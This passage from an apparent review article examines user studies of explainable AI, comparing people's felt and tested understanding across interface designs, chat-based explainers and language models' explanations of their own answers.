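In many of the 128 evaluations, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable, or whether it was more explainable than an obviously poor alternative. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

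Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies published between 2016 and 2023. Only 26 measured whether the explanations themselves were useful or satisfying. Studies that measured how understandable a system was nearly always used questionnaires, and only 5 of the 18 questionnaires were validated. The reliance on questionnaires partly follows from the review's definitions, which count understandability as a perception and list tests of people's mental models separately. This finding therefore doesn't show how many studies tested understanding.

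Lay users are especially scarce in studies of medical AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies, of which 75 included people with formal medical training. Only three looked at how people with a particular health condition used explanations. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, too few to detect anything but large effects.

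### Scoring confidence against accuracy

The ratings and test scores in the loan study had no common unit. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. If people state their confidence as the probability that they are right, it shares a unit with accuracy, and researchers can measure calibration, which is how well the two match.

Suppose three people each make 20 predictions, choosing between two options each time. Each person is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of the other ten, for an average confidence of 75%.

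| Person | Right when 90% sure | Right when 60% sure | Overall accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.285 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 75% | 0.225 |
| Cara | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% | 0.165 |

The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Anna is overconfident by 15 points, while Ben and Cara both score zero. But Ben is overconfident when he feels sure and underconfident when he doesn't, and these errors cancel out in the average. Comparing confidence with accuracy separately at each confidence level shows both errors.

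The Brier score combines calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the person's stated probability of being right on question *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer and always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Anna got more than half of her answers right but scores worse than this because she was so sure of four wrong ones.

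A study needs to report accuracy as well as calibration, because the coin tosser is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about the model. A short test is also weak evidence about any one person. Someone who really is right 90% of the time when 90% sure would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, so Ben may only have been unlucky. Luck matters much less when a study has answers from many people.

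If we read the confidence ratings in the 200-person study by Xuan and colleagues as probabilities, people were overconfident by about 8 points on the answerable statements and about 39 points on the unanswerable ones.

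## Which interface designs bring felt and demonstrated understanding closer?

An interface can bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy by helping them predict the model better or by making them less sure of themselves. The loan study mostly made people less sure, and the researchers did not retest them to see whether their predictions had also improved. Lower confidence has some value because an applicant who doubts her understanding is less likely to act on a mistaken picture of the lender's model, but she still won't know what the model will do. A better design would raise people's test scores and keep their ratings of their own understanding in line with those scores.

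### Predicting the model and checking the answer

The loan study's procedure suggests one such design. The user sees a case, predicts the model's output, and then sees the real output with an explanation. One think-aloud participant said this helped "to learn from mistakes". Another wanted to repeat the cycle and expected to gain "a much better understanding". Chromik and colleagues propose making such a procedure part of people's first session with a system, when they form their impressions of what it can do.

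In one round, the brother in the toy loan model could predict a risk of 60% for himself, see 40%, and realise that he can't add up shares from other people's explanations. But predicting his sister's or his neighbour's risk would teach him nothing, because his method gets both right. The choice of cases therefore matters, especially in a larger model. The model in the loan study has 384 possible inputs, so twenty rounds would cover only about 5% of them.

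The evidence that repeated rounds of prediction and feedback improve scores is encouraging but indirect. In the CoAX study, people who practised with feedback but no explanations later did somewhat better than guessing. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gave 160 people 30 rounds of predicting an AI's house price estimates and checking the answer. Their errors depended strongly on how many rounds they had completed (*p* < 0.0001), presumably because they improved with practice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that spent the same time studying cases without predicting first, so the benefit could come from seeing more of the AI's answers.

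Checking answers does not always help. In the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, people shown the faultiest highlighting still scored close to chance after 20 practice rounds with feedback, and their ratings did not track their scores. But when nearly everyone is guessing, differences in scores are mostly luck, so ratings could not be expected to track them.

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), users give feedback to the explanation software instead of receiving it. They played a game in which they fed five kinds of plants to an imaginary creature, and an AI predicted whether each diet would make it healthy. Players could set a range for each plant, and the software searched within those ranges for a counterfactual explanation, in this case a diet that would have worked.

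The analysis covers 70 players. One group saw counterfactuals from the team's own method, another saw counterfactuals from an older method called DiCE, and a control group saw no explanations. Both groups with explanations scored higher in the game than the control group, and the group with the team's own method scored highest. Players with explanations were also better at saying which plants mattered, with no significant difference between the two methods.

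The plant question is better evidence of understanding, because a player could score well in the game by copying the suggested diets. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the suggestions, but players with the team's method agreed more strongly that they had learned from the suggestions. The control group answered different questions, so the study can't show whether explanations made people feel they understood more. All three groups saw how their diets turned out, so it also can't show whether checking one's answers helps.

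### Adding context to the shares

A designer can also keep the SHAP shares and add the information newcomers need to understand them. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, tested this with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. Participants advised a fictional customer on the price of car insurance for herself and her 21-year-old daughter. A separate card for each feature showed how much that feature had raised or lowered the customer's price.

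For context, some participants also read an introduction to how the system sets prices and how to read the cards. Each of their cards included a sentence from an insurance expert on why the feature might matter. They also saw an extra card stating that the model does not use gender, since customers might otherwise suspect that it does.

Other participants could re-sort the cards, for example so that the features Marianne could change came first. They could also open a page for each feature that showed what her price would be at other values of that feature. These pages presented ICE curves as bar charts or lists.

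A third group had both additions, and a fourth had only the basic cards. All participants answered 22 questions with the interface still open, choosing "true", "false" or "I don't know".

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cards | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Bove and colleagues measured satisfaction using a version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which largely measures perceived understanding. Adding context to the explanations significantly raised satisfaction. It also raised test scores, though the effect fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Letting people explore the explanations significantly raised satisfaction too, but those people scored slightly lower on the test than people who could not explore. Exploration therefore seems to have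 widened the gap between felt and demonstrated understanding.

The result for context is better, but satisfaction rose about twice as much as test scores, relative to the usual spread between people on each measure. The test may also have favoured context, because some questions asked which information the model uses and whether a feature would affect another person differently, the kinds of things the added text was meant to explain. No question type asked people to predict a price for someone else, so the study doesn't show whether context helps with forward simulation.

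These results differ from the admissions study, where pages that let people change an applicant's details raised both test scores and ratings. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect insurers to be secretive and are pleased by any openness. That could explain the higher satisfaction but not the lack of improvement on the test. A simpler explanation is that the tests differed. The admissions questions were about the effects of changes, which people could learn by making changes themselves. Many of the insurance questions were about Marianne's existing price, which the basic cards already explained.

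*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that also provides context by adding generated text to SHAP explanations for users without a technical background.

### Showing whether a share is typical

People in the loan study could not tell how typical a share was. To address this, Chromik designed a new interface for the same loan data in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021). It kept the shaded table of requests and added a box plot for each feature value, such as "self-employed", showing the range of SHAP shares that value had received across all requests. A narrow box meant that the value nearly always had the same effect, while a wide one meant that its effect depended on other features.

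An orange mark warned users not to generalise from a very unusual share. Pointing at the mark highlighted other unusual shares in the same request, as a hint about which features might be interacting. Short sentences generated from templates explained the cells and plots.

In the toy model, a credit item gets a share of +15 in town and +5 in the country, so its box would stretch from 5 to 15. The brother could see from this that he shouldn't rely on his sister's +15, but not which figure applied to him. There would also be no orange mark, because both shares are equally common and marks for outliers can reveal only rare interactions.

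Sixteen people explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes, rated their understanding on the scale from the loan study, and predicted the model's output for six requests. They could look at the box plots while they answered. Chromik had chosen requests with at most two unusual shares, which should have made the test easier, but six people still did worse than random guessing.

The average rating was 4.07 out of 7. Eleven people rated themselves at 4 or above, claiming to know at least which features mattered most. Only six of them did better than guessing, compared with four of the five who rated themselves lower. The sample is tiny, but there is no sign that the people who felt they understood were the ones who did. The evaluation had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the interface raised scores or ratings.

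Participants liked the sentences' simple language, and one said that the graph was difficult to understand without them. But the sentences described one element at a time, and some people wanted a summary of the whole model. One complained of "very random correlations between different aspects", which is a reasonable complaint, since the interactions were not explained.

People can also learn to describe an AI better without learning to predict it. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) reports that people who used a redesigned explanation interface for a game-playing AI grasped more concepts about how it behaved, but were no better at predicting its moves, and possibly worse.

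### Teaching a rule and then its exceptions

Another design produces a general rule for most cases and a list of adjustments for the rest. It borrows from teaching, where students often learn a simple rule before its exceptions. Bo and colleagues, who developed the method, compare it to learning Newton's mechanics before relativity.

The AI in their main experiment was a random forest that predicted house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, a quality grade and the age of the house. To explain it, the method splits the houses into two groups, trying different thresholds on each feature. It fits a linear rule to the AI's predictions in each group and keeps the split with the smallest error. The best split was at a living area of 2,500 square feet. Most houses were smaller than that, so the rule for the smaller houses became the base rule.

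The price that the explanation gives for a house is

$$\tilde y=\sum_r\bigl(w_r+[x\in s]\,\Delta w_r\bigr)\,x_r$$

Here *x*ᵣ is the value of feature *r*, and *w*ᵣ is its weight in the base rule. The bracket [*x* ∈ *s*] equals 1 for larger houses and 0 for smaller ones, so the adjustment Δ*w*ᵣ applies only to larger houses. In one example, each extra thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $215,000 to the price of a larger one, because the adjustment adds $120,000.

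The method chooses the weights and adjustments that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ|Δ*w*ᵣ|. The penalty sets to zero any adjustment that doesn't improve the explanation enough to be worth remembering.

The toy loan model fits this format exactly. In town, the risk starts at 20%, and a credit item adds 40 points. In the country, the risk starts 20 points higher, and the 40 points for the credit item no longer apply. The brother can work out his risk as 20 + 40 + 20 − 40, which gives the correct 40%. In such a small model, this format takes as many numbers as the original table, but it takes fewer in larger models when most features work the same way in both groups.

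Each of the 160 participants used one of four types of explanation: a single rule for all houses, two separate rules for smaller and larger houses, the base rule with adjustments, or a local explanation that changed from house to house. In each of the 30 rounds, they predicted the AI's price without an explanation, predicted again after seeing the explanation, and then saw the AI's answer.

The predictions people made without an explanation are the better test of what they had learned. Those who had studied a single rule were off by an average of $270,000, compared with $173,000 across the other three groups. The average house price was about $590,000, so even the better groups were far from accurate.

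Overall, people who had studied local explanations did about as well as people who had studied two rules, and significantly worse only on larger houses. The paper reports this difference as about $105,000 but gives the same figure for one of the averages it compares, so the exact difference is doubtful.

The two versions with two rules led to similar accuracy, but the base rule with adjustments was faster to use. People who had this version or a single rule took about 47 seconds per prediction on average, compared with 56 seconds for the other groups. The benefit to understanding therefore came from dividing the houses into groups, and presenting the second rule as a set of exceptions only saved time.

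The evidence on memory is also weaker than the paper's emphasis on "memorable" explanations suggests. At the end, participants entered the weights they remembered, and the groups did not differ significantly on most of them. Each rule also adds or subtracts a fixed amount. People who had learned exceptions recalled it better than people with a single rule or local explanations, but not significantly better than people with two separate rules.

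The groups differed greatly in accuracy, but not significantly in how helpful they rated the explanations or how easy they rated the task. People who had learned from a poor explanation therefore gave little sign of knowing it was poor. Bo and colleagues did not ask people directly how well they understood the AI, and those ratings might have matched accuracy more closely.

### Showing local and global explanations together

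If people struggle to build a global picture from local explanations, an interface could show both. The two main experiments on this tested specialists, so their results may not apply to lay users.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". A global explanation showed how much concepts such as stripes, savannah and the shape of a horse affected this label in general. A local explanation showed how much each concept had affected the classifier's answer for the picture on screen.

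| Explanation | People | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The combination of global and local explanations clearly helped people predict the classifier's answers. However, no group saw only the local explanations, so these may account for the whole improvement. They may also have revealed the answers. In the study's sample question, the classifier had not detected a zebra, and the score for every concept was zero. Some participants wondered whether such scores reliably meant "not zebra". Others said they used the global scores to decide how much weight to give the local ones, so the global explanation may have had some value. Schrouff and colleagues did not test participants on new pictures without explanations or ask them how well they felt they understood the classifier.

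In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) studied a system that recommends research papers. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms most related to a user's interests, and its local explanation gave the two to four terms behind one recommendation. In the first of two studies with 30 computer science researchers each, people who had both explanations felt more confident that they could say how the system should improve. This measure was a self-rating rather than a test, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

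After the second study, Radensky and colleagues concluded that local and global explanations together were best for explaining how to improve the recommendations. But the combination seemed less helpful than the global explanation alone for spotting the system's mistakes efficiently. In the first study, nine people said they had forgotten about the local explanations or rarely used them, though the screen layout may be partly why.

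The content of the global explanation probably matters more than its presence. Separate figures for town and country would give the brother his answer, but a ranking of features by average importance wouldn't help him.

### The costs of more detail

Better explanations often take more time to use, as the interactive admissions pages did. The house-price experiment took a median of 96 minutes, though much of that was the test itself. About two-thirds of the people who attempted its screening questions (336 people) failed them. These questions checked whether people could read and use the explanation's weights, so many lay users may need more help before they can benefit from such a design.

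*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that unstructured interactive explanations can confuse or overwhelm people. The insurance study fits this warning. Exploration added little to what people knew, and those given both exploration and context scored lower than those given context alone, though that difference was small and not significant.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are less satisfied when an interface shows them how complicated the model is. People who explored Chromik's box plots rated their understanding lower (4.07) than crowd workers who explored the plainer table in the loan study (4.75), but the participants and models also differed. In the insurance study, people were more satisfied when they had more information.

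Some people distrust simple explanations, so an interface can gain their confidence by looking complicated enough. Most of the 14 students Bo and colleagues interviewed preferred explanations that varied between houses. One said it was "not very realistic" for a bathroom to add the same amount to every house. Another believed the version with exceptions would give more accurate figures than two separate rules, although it was slightly less faithful to the AI.

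A drop in perceived understanding may be appropriate, because people who understand little should say so. Lower satisfaction is a problem, though, if people then stop using an explanation that would have helped them. Studies that combine the two in one questionnaire can't show which one dropped.

According to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people with more detailed mental models of an AI tend to rely on it more in general. This helps when the AI is right, but it could make people less alert to its mistakes, even when their understanding has really improved.

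### Using a simpler model instead

All these designs try to explain a model that is too complicated to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black-box models and instead use interpretable ones, which are simple enough to read. Drawing on the same paper, Chromik argues that the word "explanation" suggests users can reach a full understanding, when they often receive only an approximation.

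*Summarize with Caution* (2022) uses the term "glass-box" for models that people can examine directly, such as decision trees, point systems and additive models. People can get an accurate picture of how such a model behaves from the model itself. The lender in the toy example could print its four percentages in every letter without needing SHAP.

A common objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately. Bo and colleagues tested this by training their rules on the true outcomes, so that the rules replaced the random forest instead of explaining it.

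| Data | Random forest | Single rule | Rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (average error) | $132,500 | $145,100 | $139,800 |
| Fuel economy (average error, miles per gallon) | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.84 |
| Heart disease (correct diagnoses) | 85% | 70% | 71% |

For houses and cars, the rule with exceptions made errors only about 5% to 7% larger than the random forest's, which could be acceptable for a model that people can read. For heart disease, it would nearly double the number of wrong diagnoses, and no hospital should accept that for a clearer explanation. The comparison used only four features in each data set and one split, so other simple models might do better, and so might a random forest with more features. How much accuracy a simple model loses evidently depends on the problem, so developers have to measure it each time.

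People also don't automatically understand a simple model. In the 200-person study by Xuan and colleagues, participants who saw the model itself, as a tree or an equation, judged only half of the answerable statements correctly. A lender that switches to a simple model would still have to test whether applicants understand it.

Errors people make when reading a complete description of a model would be easier to fix than errors they make from local explanations. A complete description already contains the information they need, so a clearer layout or some practice can help. Günther and colleagues proved that local explanations of a very flexible model may not contain that information at all.

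## Do chat and written-out explanations help or widen the gap?

Someone given only a list of SHAP shares can't ask a follow-up question. In a chat with the lender's software, the brother in the toy loan model could ask why his sister's +15 doesn't apply to him, or ask for his own figure. Language models have made such chats easy to build, and they can also turn a chart into a few paragraphs of plain prose. Chats and written explanations might help people predict a model's output, or they might only make people feel better informed, because fluent prose is easy to follow.

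### Chat compared with a dashboard

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people, more than three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer.

One group saw only the verdict. The other four could look up the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP shares and a counterfactual, through different interfaces. One group had a dashboard with tabs, and another had a scripted chat with ready-made questions to click on. A third had a similar chat that steered people towards the features they had used in their own first decision. The last group could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

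Ratings of understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted or steered chats. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that chat gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did. The clearer differences were in how people used the AI's advice.

| Explanations | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer | Minutes spent |
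|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Free chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

The third and fourth columns cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People with any kind of explanation were significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and people with the free chat did so significantly more often than those with the dashboard. Final decisions were about equally accurate in all five groups. The figures for keeping a correct answer are rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants.

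The free chat may have misled people because some users asked the chatbot for an opinion on an applicant's creditworthiness, and its reply could have felt like a second opinion. The researchers also recruited this group later, as a follow-up, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups.

### An illusion inferred from behaviour

The paper suggests that people relied too much on the AI because of an illusion of explanatory depth. This is an inference, since the researchers did not measure the illusion. Unlike Chromik and colleagues, they didn't ask anyone to explain the AI and then rate their understanding again.

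Their main evidence is a correlation. People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed (*r* = −0.29). But people who scored higher on the study's objective measure of understanding were also less likely to keep one (*r* = −0.30). If false confidence were the cause, we would expect people who understood more to keep their correct answers more often.

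The objective measure is doubtful because it compares the AI's SHAP ranking with the top three features that influenced people's own decisions. Someone could understand the AI perfectly and still prefer to judge applicants by other features. The free-chat group scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations, which the paper treats as a sign of poorer understanding. Yet their final decisions matched the AI's in 89% of cases, as often as in any group, so they may have been following the AI's verdicts without adopting its reasons.

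### Chat compared with reading

A chat might teach people something they can still use after it ends. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a preliminary study from May 2026, tested this with 42 people whose jobs involved business decisions. They predicted bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

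All participants saw plots of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could also question a chatbot that had access to the model, and the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, both groups made new predictions without this help and answered 16 questions about the model.

| Measure | Chat | Fixed answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
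| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. The researchers do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but 42 people are too few to rule out a difference. The published test statistics are compatible with anything from chat reducing the average error by about 10 rentals to chat increasing it by about 15. That is a wide range, since participants beat the model by only 21. The plots may also have left little for a chatbot to add. Participants also answered questions about trust and satisfaction, but the paper does not report the results, so the study can't show whether chat made people feel they understood more.

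*Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports both kinds of measure. Its 60 participants, none of them AI experts, studied feature attributions for an image classifier. A third read the material alone for 15 minutes. Another third discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, an existing model that handles text and images. The rest discussed it with a version that the researchers had trained further on artificial conversations about explanations, after removing answers that a separate program flagged as false.

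Before and after this, everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and took a test in which they had to pick the most accurate of three classifiers based on the classifiers' explanations. The table shows the results averaged over the study's four attribution methods.

| Help | Test before | Test after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
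| Basic chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

The trained chatbot raised both test scores and ratings, which is the best evidence that a good chat can help people learn. People who read alone took the same test twice and hardly improved, so practice can't explain the gain.

The basic chatbot is more worrying. It raised ratings by 0.80, about three-fifths as much as the trained chatbot, but raised scores by only 8 points, compared with 21. In a sample of 30 answers from each chatbot, three annotators rated about 72% of the basic one's answers as factually correct, compared with 83% of the trained one's. A chatbot that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can apparently still make people feel much better informed. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact proportions are uncertain, and the test did not require anyone to predict what a classifier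 would do.

### Text written to accompany a chart

Some people don't know what to ask a chatbot, so software can instead generate a written explanation of the chart and show it to everyone. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and seven charts, each explaining a different model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images, wrote the texts. Participants saw every chart both with and without its text, in random order.

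After each chart, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.61 without the texts and 3.96 with them, and it rose for every chart. Trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. In an earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, the rating of understanding rose by 0.43. But nobody took a test of understanding, and Truss and colleagues accept that the texts could have created either real understanding or an illusion of it.

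Some details make an illusion of understanding plausible. Each text had six parts, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, and the difference was not significant. People may have skimmed the texts, or the texts may have made the charts quicker to read. The texts also did more than explain the charts. The one about inspecting circuit boards included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works. The same text did include a warning that the heatmap showed where the model had detected an anomaly, not why the anomaly had occurred.

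Four of the charts were local explanations and three were global. The average rating was about 3.87 for the local charts and 3.67 for the global ones, with and without texts combined. The charts also differed in difficulty, which may have affected the ratings. But people who saw the explanation of a single case were at least as willing to say they understood how the model works. The texts raised ratings by about as much for local charts (0.36) as for global ones (0.32).

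The participants were not typical lay users, since 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. Those who used such tools less often gained more from the texts. The texts may have helped the people who most needed help, or less experienced readers may have been easier to impress.

### More information did not correct the first reading

In the later stages of their nine interviews, Xuan and colleagues tested whether more information would correct people's misreadings. They first showed the interviewees the SHAP shares, the counterfactual and the ICE curves side by side on a dashboard. Together, these could answer all four interview questions, but the interviewees rarely used the right explanation for each question. Many kept using a favourite for everything. One had judged feature importance from the ICE curves, then noticed that the SHAP shares seemed to agree and took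 this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another ignored the SHAP shares, saying "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for".

The interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made information easier to find, but many of the misreadings remained. One person studying the SHAP shares for a single applicant received a ranking of features for the whole model and found it "very confusing" that the two differed. The chatbot had not explained that a local ranking need not match a global one. Another interviewee read about SHAP shares but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

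Xuan and colleagues concluded that the chatbot should have told people why their first explanation could not answer the question. They drew on research into refutation texts, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and then give a correct alternative. Readers tend to revise their beliefs more after these texts than after reading only the correct information.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

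The system they built from this idea, called the Explanation Navigator, shows the user one explanation and a chat window. It responds to each question in up to four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it says why not.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question, and says why this one is suitable.

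Suppose a user looking at ICE curves asks which feature matters most. The system explains why the curves can't show this and then displays the SHAP shares. The curves stay on the screen so the user can compare the two.

A language model interprets the questions and words the replies. The researchers wrote down in advance what each explanation can show, along with the misreadings from the interviews, so the language model doesn't have to work this out. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language model can't invent the numbers.

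### The trial with 316 people

In the trial, about half of the participants saw SHAP shares and the others saw ICE curves. Each half was split into three groups. The first had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. The second could chat with a reduced version of the system, which told users why the explanation could not answer a question but went no further. The third could chat with the full system. People in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two example applicants.

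Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised that these six were unanswerable.

| Help | SHAP shares | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
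| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Each step up in the table was a significant improvement. The full system also raised scores on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP shares and by 13.4 points for ICE curves. If the chat had only taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, those scores should have fallen.

The published overall scores for SHAP shares don't quite match these figures. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the scores should be about 44% for the explanation alone and 72% with the full system, but the paper gives 49.3% and 76.0%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

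The trial had no group with plain chat, which would answer a question with a suitable explanation but not mention the limits of the first one, so we can't tell how much stating those limits adds when people also receive the right explanation. Xuan and colleagues left plain chat out because it had failed in the interviews, but that evidence comes from only nine people. The chat groups also spent about 16 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of their gain may come from the extra time.

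People took the test immediately after using the system, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The test also covered the same kinds of information as the interviews the researchers had used to design the system. Participants could therefore do well by remembering a few rules, such as "the steepest curve isn't always the most important feature". These rules are useful, but someone who knows them might not recognise an unfamiliar kind of misreading.

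Recognising that a question is unanswerable is also not the same as understanding the model. If the brother had answered "cannot tell" when asked for his own risk, he would have avoided his mistaken 60%, but he still wouldn't have known the correct figure was 40% without asking the system for a prediction about himself.

The system more than doubled how often people recognized unanswerable questions, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly. This is encouraging, but participants didn't rate how well they understood the AI model or how sure they were of each answer, so the trial can't show whether their confidence moved closer to their accuracy.

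People who were given SHAP shares and told the limits, but not offered an alternative, rated the explanation as significantly less detailed than people who had the explanation alone. Those with the full system did not give this lower rating, and they found the chatbot more useful. A designer who looked only at satisfaction might remove the statement of limits, even though it had helped people avoid mistakes.

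People often need this kind of help. According to an automatic classification of the chat logs, 77.5% of participants' questions went beyond the explanation on the screen. But people may not ask unless prompted. Participants in the two chat groups asked an average of 11.4 and 12.1 questions, only slightly more than the required ten.

### Language models that explain their own answers

In all these studies, the language model helped explain another model. Language models can also explain their own answers, and people can easily mistake a convincing justification for a reliable guide to the model's later answers.

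Suppose a model answers that bats don't lay eggs "because mammals give birth to live young". A reader would expect it to give the same answer for the platypus, which is also a mammal. If the model correctly answers that the platypus lays eggs, its explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though it sounded sensible. Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. It is a version of counterfactual simulation that uses a related question instead of an edited case. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) applied it to tasks in which a model generates text. Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour.

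Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the test to compare such explanations with feature attributions. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A model answered the first question and gave an explanation. A predictor then had to guess the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The value of the explanation is the difference in accuracy:

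$$\Delta=\text{accuracy of }P(x,y,e,x')-\text{accuracy of }P(x,y,x')$$

Here *P* is the predictor, *x* is the passage with the first question, *y* is the model's answer to it, *e* is the explanation, and *x*′ is the same passage with the second question. The predictor was GPT-5-mini, another language model, and no people took part.

The table shows the average gain for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three small models from 2024. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

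| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 13.8 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8.6 |
| A justification after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent text | 2.1 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 |

The justification after the answer is closest to what people get when they ask a chatbot why it said something, and it hardly helped. When a language model rewrote the attributions in smoother prose, they lost most of their value for prediction. In the chart study by Truss and colleagues, broadly similar text raised people's ratings of their understanding. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but a smoother explanation could plausibly leave readers more confident and less able to predict the model.

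Step-by-step reasoning did best, but partly because it helped the predictor with the question itself. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the model's reasoning, the predictor gave a date. With the reasoning, which stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to answer.

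Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama in particular.

With a different predictor, DeepSeek-R1, step-by-step reasoning again gave the largest gain for Llama. As another check, Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the answers of the models they were studying. Adding the step-by-step reasoning to the training consistently helped, but the results for attributions often did not match those from GPT-5-mini.

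Hong and Roth say it is an open question how closely a language model's predictions match what people would infer from the same explanation. A language model can process every line of a long chain of reasoning, but the crowd workers in the loan study spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations.
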